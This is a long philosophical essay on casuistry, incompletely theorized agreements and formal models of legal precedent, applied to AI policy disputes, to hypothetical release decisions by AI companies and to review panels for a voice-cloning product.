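In 2020 Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and colleagues in Britain and China applied this kind of reasoning to cooperation on AI between Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other. They thought people often underestimate how much misunderstanding, relative to real differences in values, undermines trust between these regions. Talk of a race for AI makes the mistrust worse.

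ÓhÉigeartaigh and his colleagues argue that deep differences need not prevent cooperation. Countries don't have to adopt the same standards for every use of AI, and they can sometimes agree on a practical question while disagreeing about abstract values. Someone therefore has to work out where common standards are necessary and where countries can safely set their own. For example, a country's rules on companion robots for the elderly may matter little to its neighbours, while its rules on autonomous weapons matter a great deal. ÓhÉigeartaigh's team gives much of this work to academics, and recommends translating important documents, exchanging researchers, and holding major conferences on different continents in turn.

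These proposals are inexpensive and would probably reduce misunderstanding, but they would do less to resolve conflicting interests. Two governments that want the same military advantage may understand each other well, and academics who agree at a conference can't make commitments for either government.

### Near-term and long-term worries about AI

AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's term into the field in 2021. They wanted to reconcile experts who concentrated on harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance, with those who worried more about what much more capable systems might do later, including catastrophes that could threaten whole societies. Stix and Maas thought people exaggerated the differences between the groups, and that policymakers might come to treat a divided field as a set of competing lobbies.

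In "Bridging the gap: the case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI policy", Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas set two conditions for using such an agreement. The underlying disagreement must look intractable, either because nobody can settle it soon or because there isn't time to argue it through. There must also be an urgent practical problem that both sides want to solve. They admit they are assuming that AI policy meets both conditions, and they accept that others may dispute the urgency.

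The historical evidence comes from three other technologies. In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley over what nanotechnology could do became a caricature of the whole field. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete policy goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

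These examples suggest that experts have more influence when they are united. They provide less evidence about whether experts should keep quiet about their deeper disagreements. The biologists at Asilomar, for instance, mostly wanted to continue their research safely, so they already had much in common.

Stix and Maas name several subjects on which the two groups might agree:

- how cautious researchers should be about publishing work that others could misuse;
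- international limits on military AI;
- protection against disinformation made with AI;
- limits on systems that governments or companies could use to manipulate people.

When considering publication, one group might fear fraud and abuse of vulnerable people, while the other fears the eventual open release of far more powerful systems. Both could support a review before publication.

Stix and Maas warn that such an agreement may be brittle, because the parties haven't explored where their agreement ends. Suppose that people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms both support testing AI models before release, and a developer then offers a powerful model only to a few large companies. The first group may welcome the restriction, while the second may object that it gives those companies even more power. Stix and Maas also regard such an agreement as a stopgap. If the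 parties adopt one too early, they may cut short a discussion that would have led both to a better policy.

The most serious risk they identify is vagueness. They contrast a statement that developers should "ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that names specific safety tests, which people can carry out. They call agreement on such vague principles the worst of both worlds, because the parties give up the argument about principles and get no policy in return. One way to check for vagueness is to see whether the parties can all name the same system that the agreement would keep off the market.

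*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) also proposes applying Sunstein's theory to the training of AI models, but does not test the idea. In policy, a public dispute in 2023 showed how hard it can be to follow Stix and Maas's advice. That March the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for its work on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors of their well-known paper on the harms of language models published a reply. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. But they thought the letter's talk of powerful future minds distracted readers from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

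The two sides agreed on a particular measure and still publicly opposed each other. Both might have supported a joint statement on watermarks that didn't explain why they mattered. But that statement would have left out the pause, which was the main reason for writing the letter.

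## What an agreed case commits the parties to

As the widow's request showed, people who sign the same decision for different reasons may have settled only one case. Common-law judges face this problem constantly, because each decision is supposed to constrain later courts even if the judges who made it disagreed about what justified it. John Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) treats precedent as a kind of logic, in which decisions about particular cases generalise to later ones but leave later courts some freedom. Horty has worked out two versions, the result model and the reason model, which differ on how much an agreed decision commits people to.

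### The result model

Both models describe a case as a set of factors, each of which counts for or against a decision. An AI system's ability to break into computers counts for withholding it, and its usefulness to people defending them counts for releasing it. Choosing the factors takes judgement, and some critics of analogy think it takes a principle, but Horty's models start from a list that everyone accepts.

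In the result model, an earlier decision binds a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the same outcome, meaning that it has every factor that favoured the outcome the first time and no new factor against it. If the voice company turns the widow down, it must also turn down another widow whose husband also left no consent and wrote that he hated the idea. It may still say yes to a widow whose husband spent his last weeks recording bedtime stories, because that is a new factor in favour of copying.

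In symbols, let X be the factors in the earlier case and Y the factors in the new one. For(X) is the part of X that favours the outcome of the earlier case, and Against(X) is the part that favours the opposite outcome. The earlier decision requires the same outcome in the new case exactly when

For(X) ⊆ For(Y) and Against(Y) ⊆ Against(X),

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

A group can break this constraint. If the company refuses the first widow but agrees to copy the voice of the man who hated the idea, it must refuse the next ordinary request because it refused the first widow, and also grant it because it granted a request with more against it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) works through a similar clash between court decisions and finds that the facts alone can't settle the later case. To resolve such clashes, *When Precedents Clash* (2024) also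 records which court heard each case and the order in which the cases were decided. A company could do something similar by ruling that its board's decisions override those of its product teams.

### The reason model

The result model leaves out the reasons judges give. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that a precedent is a decision about how the reasons in one case balanced, not a rule like those created by statute. On his view, later courts must treat that decision as correct. Horty built the reason model on this idea. In his version, the court's stated reason outranks the factors on the other side, and later courts must respect that ranking.

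Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, describes an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The passenger claims discrimination and points out that the animal was on a leash or in a cage. The court rules for the airline because the crocodile was a safety or hygiene risk. Another passenger then wants to bring her assistance dog, which is also on a leash and also a safety or hygiene risk. The court can't use the leash as its reason to rule for her, because it ranked that reason below the risk in the crocodile case. It may rule for her on the ground that she needs the dog's assistance, which was not true of the crocodile. A later court can therefore either follow the precedent or distinguish it, and it can distinguish it only by citing a new reason for the other side.

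To put this in symbols, write a decided case as ⟨X, R, s⟩, where X is the set of factors, R the stated reason and s the outcome. R must be part of For(X), so a court can't cite a feature that the case lacked. Let U and V be two sets of factors, with U favouring the opposite outcome and V favouring s. The decision ranks V above U, written U < V, whenever

U ⊆ Against(X) and R ⊆ V.

A body of decisions is inconsistent if it implies, for some pair of reasons, that each outweighs the other. A later court may decide a new case either way, for any reason present in that case, as long as the body of decisions stays consistent. If every way of deciding for one side would make it inconsistent, the court must decide for the other.

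The crocodile case gives {leash} < {safety risk}. Ruling for the dog's owner because of the leash would give {safety risk} < {leash}, which contradicts that ordering, but ruling for her because she needs the dog would give {safety risk} < {assistance animal}, which creates no contradiction.

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which the stated reason includes every factor that favoured the outcome. The two models differ only when a court says that some of those factors would have been enough without the others. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty describes courts as gradually producing a society-wide ranking of reasons, with each court adding what its own case requires. He thinks this helps to justify precedent because it helps people coordinate.

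### The monitored system

Suppose that two AI companies, Alder and Birch, are deciding whether to release a system they built together. Three factors matter:

- h: it has strong hacking ability (for withholding);
- u: nobody monitors how customers use it (for withholding);
- d: it is valuable to people who defend computer networks (for release).

Alder and Birch agree to withhold the system. Alder's reason is its hacking ability, {h}, and Birch's is the lack of monitoring, {u}. A few months later they consider another system, which is the same except that the companies now monitor its use. Its factors are {h, d}.

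Under the result model, the agreed case does not commit the parties to any decision about the monitored system, because the reasons for withholding it are weaker. The monitored system has only one of the two factors that favoured withholding the original.

Alder's reason commits it to voting to withhold the monitored system. By withholding the original because of its hacking ability, Alder ranked that ability above the defensive value ({d} < {h}). Releasing the monitored system for its defensive value would imply the reverse ({h} < {d}). Birch ranked the missing monitoring above the defensive value ({d} < {u}). It also ranked the two dangers together above the defensive value, but it never said whether the hacking ability alone would have been enough, so it may vote either way. Alder may feel betrayed if Birch votes for release, but Birch will have kept to everything it agreed to.

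The agreement still does some work. The table gives the consequences for several possible successors to the original system.

| Next system | Outcome alone | Alder's reason | Birch's reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same, but monitored | Open | Withhold | Open |
| Same, but with little hacking ability | Open | Open | Withhold |
| Same, but thieves could also copy it easily | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
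| Same, but with no defensive value | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Same, but it also speeds up drug research | Open | Open, if the reason for release includes the research | Open, if the reason for release includes the research |

Whatever their reasons for withholding a system, the companies would be inconsistent if they released another that was worse in some respects and better in none. This commitment is real but rules out few new systems, because developers constantly improve their safeguards and find new uses for their systems.

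The example also depends on how the companies count monitoring. If they treat it as a factor for release, rather than as the removal of a factor against release, Alder is free too, because it can cite the monitoring as its reason to release the system without contradicting its ranking of hacking ability above defensive value. Mullins discusses the same choice in law. The lack of a leash seems to be a reason for keeping an animal off a plane. But if a company sues a rival for stealing trade secrets, proof that the rival bribed its staff helps the company, while the absence of bribery doesn't help the rival. Monitoring seems more like the absence of bribery, since nobody would release a dangerous system merely because somebody was watching its users. A company might disagree if the monitoring taught it how attackers work.

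If Alder and Birch treat the absence of a factor as a reason, they also need a rule for missing information. For example, if another firm runs the system on its own computers, they may not know whether anyone is monitoring it, and they would have to decide whether to treat it as unmonitored.

### Rewriting the reason afterwards

Suppose a competitor releases a similar system, and Alder now wants to release the monitored one. Alder could say that it had withheld the original because of the hacking ability and the missing monitoring together. Its reason would then be {h, u}, and Alder would no longer be bound by the ranking {d} < {h}.

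Mullins calls this move restrictive reinterpretation, and judges make it too. English law once held employees, rather than their employer, liable for injuring fellow employees. The House of Lords avoided this rule by reading the earlier decisions as applying only to employees in the same enterprise or activity. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn described the extreme form, in which a court confines a precedent to its facts.

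Alder's freedom to rewrite has limits. If thieves couldn't easily copy the original, Alder can't give easy copying as its reason for withholding it, and it can't claim to have decided to release it. But Mullins proves that if a court narrows every stated reason as far as the facts allow, the reason model requires exactly what the result model requires. If Alder may narrow its reasons in the same way, they add nothing to what the decision alone requires.

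Distinguishing an old case tells outsiders more about what a company will do next, whereas narrowing the reason for it leaves them knowing less. If Alder releases a later system because it speeds up drug research, it adds a new ranking and keeps all the old ones. Horty counts narrowing as a form of overruling. Mullins agrees but considers it a milder form, because the facts and outcome of the old case remain binding. He suggests that a court's wording constrains later judges only informally, and that the constraint grows as judges in other cases interpret the case the same way. Two companies with a handful of joint decisions have little such history to constrain them, so they could require the same approval for narrowing a reason as for reversing a decision.

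### Voting on reasons or on decisions

Alder and Birch at least agreed about the original system. Groups that decide by majority face a further problem, which the political theorist Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit call the discursive dilemma. Suppose the three members of a release committee all agree to withhold a system if it is both dangerous and inadequately safeguarded, and otherwise to release it.

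| | Is the system dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should we withhold it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul | Yes | No | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee is inconsistent even though each of its members is consistent. It votes two to one that the system is dangerous and two to one that the safeguards are inadequate, but then votes two to one against doing what those findings require.

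The committee could vote only on the premises and let the decision follow from them. It would then withhold the system and could publish a coherent explanation, but two of its three members would think the decision wrong. Members would also have a motive to misreport their views. Paul, for example, believes the system is dangerous but wants to release it, and he could secure its release by voting that it is harmless.

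If the committee votes only on the conclusion, it releases the system, as most of its members want. But it can't explain the decision with a view that most members hold, because most deny that the system is safe and most deny that the safeguards are good enough. The decision also gives little guidance for the next system. If that system has the same safeguards but is powerful enough that Ruth also considers it dangerous, she will join Ines and the committee will withhold it. If it is no more dangerous than the first but has no safeguards, Paul will join Ines, with the same result. Predicting either change requires knowing the members' individual reasons, not just the committee's decision.

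List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond majority voting to any procedure that gives every member equal weight and settles each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. No such procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to linked questions for every combination of consistent views the members might hold. Voting on the premises avoids the inconsistency because the members' opinions about withholding no longer count directly.

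Casuists have reason to prefer voting on the conclusion. If people are surer of their judgments about cases than of their reasons, as Toulmin thought the National Commission's members were, it is odd to let a vote on the reasons override those judgments. But a release committee, unlike the Commission, faces the same question repeatedly and has to treat similar systems alike. It could vote on both the reasons and the conclusion and, if the results conflict, discuss the case again before deciding. Ruth might then persuade Paul that the safeguards are weak, or learn from him that the system is more dangerous than she thought.

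The premises are themselves conclusions from more detailed evidence. A committee decides whether a system is "dangerous" by looking at test results, what earlier systems could do and who is likely to use it. Legal theorists disagree about whether precedents should bind at the level of these intermediate conclusions. Canavotto and Horty, in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, defend a role for them against Trevor Bench-Capon, who argues that they play no part in how precedents constrain later courts. For AI systems, intermediate conclusions seem essential, because companies need a shared test of danger, and earlier rulings on which results count as strong hacking ability could supply one. In the simple version of both models, a system either has strong hacking ability or lacks it, so somebody has to decide where the line falls.

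### Whether to record the reasons

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) points out that a judge who gives reasons informs the people who will later use the case as a precedent. A written reason would do the same for later employees at a company whose staff change every few years. It also lets outsiders notice when the company contradicts itself.

But Sunstein's case for keeping quiet about theory applies to narrower reasons too, if each side rejects the other's. Recording a reason can also commit a group to more than it intended. Alder's reason would require the companies to withhold every system with strong hacking ability if its defensive value were the only factor for release. Even if somebody invented a far better safeguard, the companies would have to keep withholding these systems unless they counted the safeguard as a factor for release. People who know their words will bind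 them may write vaguely or list every factor they can think of, and a reason that includes every factor adds nothing to the result.

Recording each party's reason separately avoids some of this. Alder and Birch would each be bound in future votes by their own reason, and neither would have to endorse the other's. They would still have no joint answer for the monitored system, but both would know that in advance. Separate reasons seem the best choice for parties that can agree on little beyond the case in front of them. The record would also show each company which circumstances would free the other to change its vote, which is useful to a company that distrusts its partner.

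An earlier proposal by Caputo would collect something similar from the public, for use in training AI models. Each person would pick a principle, such as fairness, read a language model's examples of how it might apply, and mark those that match what they meant. Researchers would then look for similar cases where people who chose different principles gave the same answer. The data might also show where the agreement is likely to end, because they would include people's principles as well as their answers. Caputo warns that language models may mostly produce typical examples of a word's meaning. These would be of limited help, because people with different principles are more likely to disagree about unusual examples.

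### Precedents for machines

Canavotto and Horty have proposed this kind of precedent as a basis for machine ethics, the field that tries to design machines that act acceptably. In one of the two older approaches, engineers write the moral rules by hand. They can then read the rules the machine will follow, but they have to foresee every complication. In the other, they train the machine on examples, as the developers of a system called Delphi did with a large collection of moral judgments. The machine may then cope well with new situations, but Canavotto and Horty object that nobody can tell which norms it has learned.

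*Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) proposes a way of giving machines norms that is modelled on common-law courts, with a robot childminder as a possible application. Different people could contribute norms one decision at a time, each in response to particular circumstances. For example, a mother might tell the robot to keep her bored son indoors because it is raining. The robot would record that rain outranks boredom. If the father later lets the boy out in the rain because a friend has come to visit, his ruling is consistent with hers, and the robot adds that a friend's visit outranks rain. If he lets the boy out merely because the boy is bored, he contradicts her, and the parents have to decide whose ruling stands.

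The parents never need to agree on a theory of child-rearing, and they can inspect every ranking and trace it to the person who made it. Horty is also working on a project with the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Mateis. According to WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, the project aims to translate large sets of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and to derive complicated norms from simple decisions.

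A robot that relies on precedents will often have no answer. Suppose the parents have ruled that a friend's visit outranks rain and, on another day, that it outranks unfinished homework. Neither ruling settles what to do when it is raining and the homework is unfinished, so the robot would have to ask the parents.

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, describe a program that would give an answer. It estimates a numerical weight for each reason from cases whose right answers people already know, then adds up the weights in new cases. If rain and homework each weigh 2 and the visit weighs 3, the boy stays in, because 4 is more than 3. But a weight of 5 for the visit fits the parents' two rulings just as well, and then the boy goes out. Unless the parents supply more cases, the robot's answer depends on which weights the program happens to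 find.

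## Objections to casuistry and the replies

Carson Strong's 1999 defence of casuistry, which recommends comparing each case with at least two paradigms, answers five objections:

- it requires a uniformity of views that modern societies lack;
- it can't produce consensus on controversial issues;
- it gives people no way to criticise their intuitions about cases;
- its conclusions change with the choice of paradigm;
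- casuists can't say what their conclusions rest on.

Strong argues that four of these five objections fail against Jonsen's version of the method and that all five fail against his own. He doesn't list the oldest objection, which is that a clever casuist can excuse almost anything.

### Laxity

In January 1656 the theologians of the Sorbonne were about to condemn Antoine Arnauld, a leader of the Jansenists. The Jansenists were a strict Catholic movement that opposed the Jesuits. Blaise Pascal began writing anonymous letters to help Arnauld's friends win over the public. The first came too late to help Arnauld, but Pascal had written eighteen by March 1657. In the early letters a naive narrator questions a friendly Jesuit, who proudly explains what his order's casuists have learned to permit.

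In *The Provincial Letters*, Pascal has a Jesuit begin with probable opinions and quote the rule that "a single very grave doctor may render an opinion probable". Learned casuists disagree about nearly everything, so a person can usually find one on each side and follow whichever he likes. The narrator asks whether he may choose an opinion that is both less probable and less safe than another. The Jesuit says yes, and names an authority in Rome who agrees.

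An opinion could count as probable because good arguments supported it or because someone of standing held it. Biggar and Bedau, in their encyclopedia articles on casuistry, call these intrinsic and extrinsic probability. Under probabilism, a person could therefore follow one famous authority without answering the stronger arguments on the other side.

Other techniques helped the rich and well connected. The Gospel tells people to give alms out of their superfluity, meaning what they have to spare. The Jesuit theologian Vasquez held that money set aside to improve one's own position, or that of one's relatives, is not superfluous, so hardly anyone has anything to spare, kings included. Pope Gregory XIV had denied assassins sanctuary in churches, but some casuists defined an assassin as a paid killer, which left sanctuary open to a man who killed treacherously as a favour to his friends. The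 casuist Antonino Diana got around a ruling by three popes by granting that their opinion was probable and adding that the opposite opinion was probable too.

According to Malinowski-Charles and Bernier (2026), in *Ethics and Casuistry*, Pascal believed that the Jesuits wanted followers more than they wanted to save souls, and therefore supplied a few strict confessors for the devout and many lenient ones for everyone else. Pascal himself held that God's law leaves no room for compromise.

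Jonsen and Toulmin reply that Pascal exposed an abuse of casuistry, not a fault in the method. Gaffney thinks the best historical parts of their book are those on usury, equivocation and killing to avenge an insult. The part on insults describes a failure. Theologians started from the accepted case of a man who kills an attacker to save his own life. They extended it to the defence of property and then of honour, until some allowed a gentleman to kill a man who had slapped him. Pope Innocent XI condemned that conclusion in 1679.

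The reply succeeds against the charge that comparing cases inevitably leads to laxity. Casuists can compare cases without accepting probabilism. Vasquez and the casuists who redefined "assassin" also evaded general rules by reinterpreting a word, which people who start from principles can do just as easily. (Biggar and Bedau's articles allow that Pascal may have caricatured the casuists unfairly.) But Jonsen and Toulmin don't identify anything in the method that would have stopped the slide from permitting killing in self-defence to permitting it over a slap, since each step was short. The popes stopped it from outside the method by condemning lax conclusions in 1665, 1666 and 1679, and laxism had almost disappeared by the end of the century.

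A company that consults experts until one of them approves its product is relying on extrinsic probability, and it has no equivalent of the pope to overrule it. Publishing every opinion it received, including the unfavourable ones, would be an easy partial substitute for that oversight. Pascal's Jesuit also describes how a new opinion becomes accepted: a casuist puts it forward, the Church doesn't object, and after some years people take the silence for approval. In the same way, if one AI developer drops a safeguard and nobody complains, developers could come to treat its removal as normal.

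### Hidden principles

Beauchamp and Childress hold that nobody can compare cases without general norms. In Beauchamp's example, one person can't survive without another's bone marrow. No number of facts about the two people can establish that the second ought to donate without a premise about values, such as that people ought to donate marrow to save lives. Beauchamp thinks talk of paradigm cases only hides this premise. He also considers Jonsen's maxims principles under another name, because Jonsen selects and weighs them in the circumstances of each case, as a principlist would.

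Arras, a philosopher who worked on cases at a New York hospital, was quite sympathetic to casuistry, but he made a similar point about sorting in *Principles and Particularity*. He argued that a casuist who places a case in one line of cases and not another must have some idea of what makes cases morally alike. He dismissed the notion that people can see this without general ideas as "immaculate perception".

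Principlists can also point to the Belmont Report, in which the commissioners connected each of their three principles with a practice:

- respect for persons, with informed consent;
- beneficence, with weighing the risks of a study against its benefits;
- justice, with the selection of subjects.

Toulmin could answer that the commissioners had been making recommendations for three years before they published this scheme. But the same three principles may still have guided them, since several commissioners, including Jonsen, were already arguing from those principles in the 1977 report on children.

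Casuists have two better replies. First, Hanson, another philosopher, questions the sharp line between facts and values that Beauchamp's argument assumes. A person who says that the Tuskegee doctors deceived sick men and let them go untreated is stating facts, but has already largely judged the doctors. Second, principlists face the same difficulty. If comparing two cases always requires a norm, then deciding whether that norm covers a case requires another norm, and so on, so principlists must also rely on trained judgment at some point.

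Many writers now think casuistry and principlism have converged. Arras recalls that an early edition of Beauchamp and Childress's book contained a chart in which theories justified principles, principles justified rules, and rules justified judgments. Beauchamp and Childress later adopted what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. Moderate casuists accept that principles can guide decisions as well as summarise past ones. A doctor who has learned from many cases to keep patients' secrets has a reason to keep the next patient's secret too. *Cases and Judgments in Ethical Reasoning* (1992), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that on many points casuists and theorists differ only in emphasis and degree. It proposes a model in which neither judgments nor norms always take priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia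 of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* likewise places casuistry and principlism on a single spectrum.

The objection succeeds against anyone who claims to compare cases without norms, but few casuists now claim this. The norms needed for comparison can be very modest. To compare the widow's request with a comedian's impression of a politician, the voice company's staff must agree that a speaker's consent matters. They don't have to agree on why, or on how much it matters compared with everything else.

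The convergence also helps a single person more than it helps a group. Reflective equilibrium is a way for someone to make their own beliefs coherent, and the utilitarian and the rights theorist could each do this and still disagree about the widow.

### Bias in choosing and describing cases

The philosopher Loretta Kopelman argued in 1994 that bias can enter casuistry when someone describes a case, frames the question or chooses cases for comparison. Arras noticed that doctors and nurses usually supplied the facts in published bioethics cases, which rarely ran longer than a few paragraphs. He described the same patient twice to show what a case description can leave out.

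In the short version of the case, a drug user with HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his isolation room in a public hospital in the Bronx, and the staff fear he will infect other people. Readers who know only this will probably lean towards saying that the staff may lock him in.

The long version comes from a 1992 report on tuberculosis. The man's room was very cold and the hospital was short of blankets. The staff had promised him a television and a telephone, and when neither was connected he went looking for them. Nurses took away his clothes to stop him wandering. When he wandered anyway, a guard handcuffed him to the bed by his hands and feet. He refused one of his drugs when the staff injected it into his muscles, which hurt, but accepted it once they found they could give it through a vein. After about a week they moved him to a warmer room with a television and a working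 telephone. Although he later started pulling out his drips, readers of the long version are likely to ask what the hospital should have done before handcuffing him.

The label on a case can matter as much as its length. Obstetricians speak of "maternal-fetal conflicts", a phrase that Arras thinks draws attention away from conflicts between the mother and her doctors. A new label can also help, as it did in one intensive care unit where a family wanted to wind down a patient's treatment. Some of the staff agreed, while others objected that the unit existed to treat people aggressively. Arras's colleague Nancy Dubler suggested that the case was really about how to provide hospice care inside an intensive care unit, and both sides welcomed this as a way out of the disagreement.

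Casuists can reply that a badly described case needs a better description. They should use long, real cases and collect accounts from people in different positions, such as the patient's social worker as well as his nurses. Strong's method adds another check by comparing the patient with more than one kind of case. A hospital committee that compares him only with other quarantined patients is already leaning toward detaining him. If it also compares him with a patient whom nurses tied down for being a nuisance, it has to explain how his case differs.

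Beauchamp objects that casuists have no clear way to prevent a biased development of cases. Strong's second paradigm provides a way, but only if the two paradigms point towards different answers. Principlists have no advantage here, because they rely on the same nurses for information about the patient.

### Dependence on a shared culture

Kevin Wildes, a Jesuit philosopher, argued in 1993 that Jonsen and Toulmin had misunderstood the tradition they wanted to revive. The early casuists worked within a church whose members largely shared their values, and which had the authority to settle disputes. Wildes thought the method could not work the same way in a society without shared values or such an authority. Tristram Engelhardt, whose theory of research on children the National Commission had criticised, argued that such commissions agree because the people who appoint them choose members who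 already think alike.

Paradigms vary with time and place. An American ethics committee of the 1990s would have considered it clearly wrong to hide a cancer diagnosis from a competent patient. Arras describes a documentary about a Japanese cancer ward of the same period, where one patient wanted to know the truth and talked to other patients about their illness. The staff's temporary solution was to send her on long walks in the hospital gardens. Thomas Percival, the English physician whose 1803 book was the model for the American Medical Association's first code of ethics, thought it a "gross and unfeeling wrong" to tell patients a truth that might kill them.

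Appealing to principles doesn't remove the difficulty. In the early 1990s Americans and Germans both valued a woman's autonomy and partly agreed on what it meant, but they disagreed about what it required. American law gave women a nearly absolute right to an abortion but little help from the community, while German law restricted abortion more and offered them services and funding.

Strong denies that casuistry needs uniform views. The Commission's experience partly supports him. Its members included a committed opponent of abortion and people who disagreed with him, yet they agreed on most of their rules for research on children. They needed to share only the paradigms for the question in front of them. But the young lawyer who told the Commission that all research on young children was unacceptable was a witness and had no vote. If he had been a member, the Commission would hardly have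 been unanimous on so many of those rules.

Engelhardt's explanation is therefore probably partly right, but we can't tell how much it explains, because nobody ran a second commission with different members. Wildes's objection seems too strong for groups that share some paradigms, but he is right that such groups can't expect outsiders who reject those paradigms to accept the result.

### A panel paid by the company

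Suppose the voice company decides to sell a product called Memorial Voices, which copies dead people's voices for their relatives. It sets up a panel of five outside experts to review the product. The company chooses the members, pays them an annual fee and decides each year whether to reappoint them. Its product team writes up the cases the panel discusses.

The panel is badly exposed to bias. The product's name suggests comfort and remembrance. The case files describe the widow and her children, but not the man whose brother used a copy of his voice to endorse a business. The product team may have left him out innocently, because complaints go to another department. If the panel follows Strong's advice and asks for two paradigms, the company can offer old phone messages and a published diary, both of which favour approval. The second paradigm is useful only if someone with a reason to oppose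 the product chooses it. Arras warned that ethicists who accept their employers' descriptions of cases would end up "playing the role of Jeeves", the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories.

The objection about shared culture also applies to the panel. The company is unlikely to appoint anyone who thinks copying a dead person's voice is always wrong. Its five experts may come from five countries and three religions and still all believe that the product should exist in some form. Their agreement would show only that people who accept the product can agree on its conditions. They also have a reason to please the company, which decides whether to reappoint them.

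Both objections succeed against this panel when it approves the product. A rejection is much better evidence than an approval, because it requires the members to go against the company's interest and perhaps their own.

The National Commission had some protection against these problems because researchers held only five of its eleven seats and it met in public. The company could get similar protection by letting an independent body appoint the members for a single fixed term. It could also allow them to collect cases from people who had complained, invite a critic of the product to choose one of the paradigms, and publish any dissent. These changes would largely meet the objection about bias. They would do less to meet the one about shared culture, because the independent body would itself have to decide whose views were worth including.

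### Conservatism and institutions

Casuists start from settled judgments, which tend to reflect existing practice, and then consider each new case on its own. Critics therefore worry that even a fair panel may be asked only whether to approve one product at a time.

In the tuberculosis case, asking only whether to lock the man in takes the hospital's conditions for granted. The staff lacked masks that would protect them from his infection, and the doctor in charge of him, who was pregnant, had never seen or spoken to him. The hospital could not find a blanket, but after the health department issued a detention order, it kept a guard outside his door at all times, which costs about $100,000 a year. Someone who only compared him with other infectious patients might never ask why the hospital could provide the guard but not the blanket.

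Casuists can answer the charge of conservatism by saying that they can revise their paradigms, as courts overrule old decisions. The Paris scholars who approved maritime insurance, for example, were hardly defending the status quo. This reply largely succeeds, but that revision suited the merchants who asked for it, and people with less money may wait longer for revisions that suit them.

Casuists can also say that a fuller account of a case brings the institution into view, as Arras's long version did, but even a very full account can leave it out. Arras discusses a well-known article by Timothy Quill, a doctor, about a cancer patient called Diane who asked for his help to die. Quill describes her recovery from an earlier cancer and from alcoholism, his own doubts, and their long relationship. Arras admired the article but thought it paid too little attention to social conditions in a country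 where millions of people lacked adequate care, including pain relief and treatment for depression. Somebody deciding whether to permit assisted suicide in general has to think about patients who, unlike Diane, don't have a devoted doctor, and more detail about her case would not provide information about them.

AI products can raise the same difficulty. A voice company might approve ten new uses of its system, each going only slightly further than the last, and help bring about a situation where nobody can trust a phone call, even though no single approval would have looked like the cause.

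A casuist can respond by treating the arrangement itself as a case and asking whether a company may appoint the people who review its products. Nearly everyone agrees that nobody should judge their own lawsuit. But most people accept that companies pay the accountants who audit them, provided that the auditors follow outside rules and can lose their licences. The voice company's panel seems closer to the lawsuit than to the audit. So the method can deal with institutions, but somebody has to raise the question, which a panel that may discuss only products can't do.

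### Which likeness matters

In 1889 a thief stole money from a passenger's locked cabin on an overnight steamboat in New York. If the boat was like an inn, its owners had to repay the passenger even if they had not been careless. If it was like a railway sleeping car, they had to repay him only if they had been careless. The boat rented out private rooms, as an inn does, and carried passengers between cities, as a train does. New York's highest court decided in 1896 that it was like an inn.

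The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin deny that a judge can reach such a decision by analogy alone. Any two things are alike in countless ways, and the judge needs some way to tell which likenesses matter. In their 2008 book on legal reasoning, they argue that she can either rely on an intuition that the boat is more like an inn or deduce the answer from a rule, for instance that people who rent private rooms to travellers are liable for thefts from their guests. They conclude that neither is a separate, analogical kind of reasoning.

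Horty's models of precedent don't resolve this objection, because they start from a list of relevant factors that everyone has accepted. Strong's method gives casuists a better reply, since two settled cases with opposite answers help show which features matter.

A court decision that Strong cites can illustrate this. In 1952 the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order for a blood transfusion that was very likely to save a baby, whose parents had refused it because they were Jehovah's Witnesses. But if other parents refused, for similar religious reasons, a painful treatment that would give their dying child one chance in a hundred, most people would let them. Both cases involve a dying child and a religious objection, so those features can't explain why the answers differ, but the chance of success and the suffering can.

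The second decision concerned a twelve-year-old girl in Tennessee with bone cancer, whose father refused chemotherapy on religious grounds. The treatment was harsh and offered a real but far from certain chance of survival. After the first comparison, people know to ask how good that chance was and how much she would suffer. The court ordered the treatment in 1983.

Alexander and Sherwin could fairly say that this only moves the difficulty. Settled cases usually differ in several ways, and somebody may insist that the important difference is one nobody has listed, such as whether the child is old enough to have an opinion. Two paradigms also don't show at what point between them the answer changes. If the parties start from different pairs of paradigms, the conclusion can still depend on that choice, so Strong's claim to have answered that objection holds only when they accept the same pair.

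Comparison alone therefore doesn't settle a hard case, but it can reduce what the parties have to argue about. Two people who still disagree about the girl in Tennessee can at least see that they disagree about how much suffering a given chance of survival would justify. They don't have to settle how much authority parents have over their children or whether the father's religion is true.

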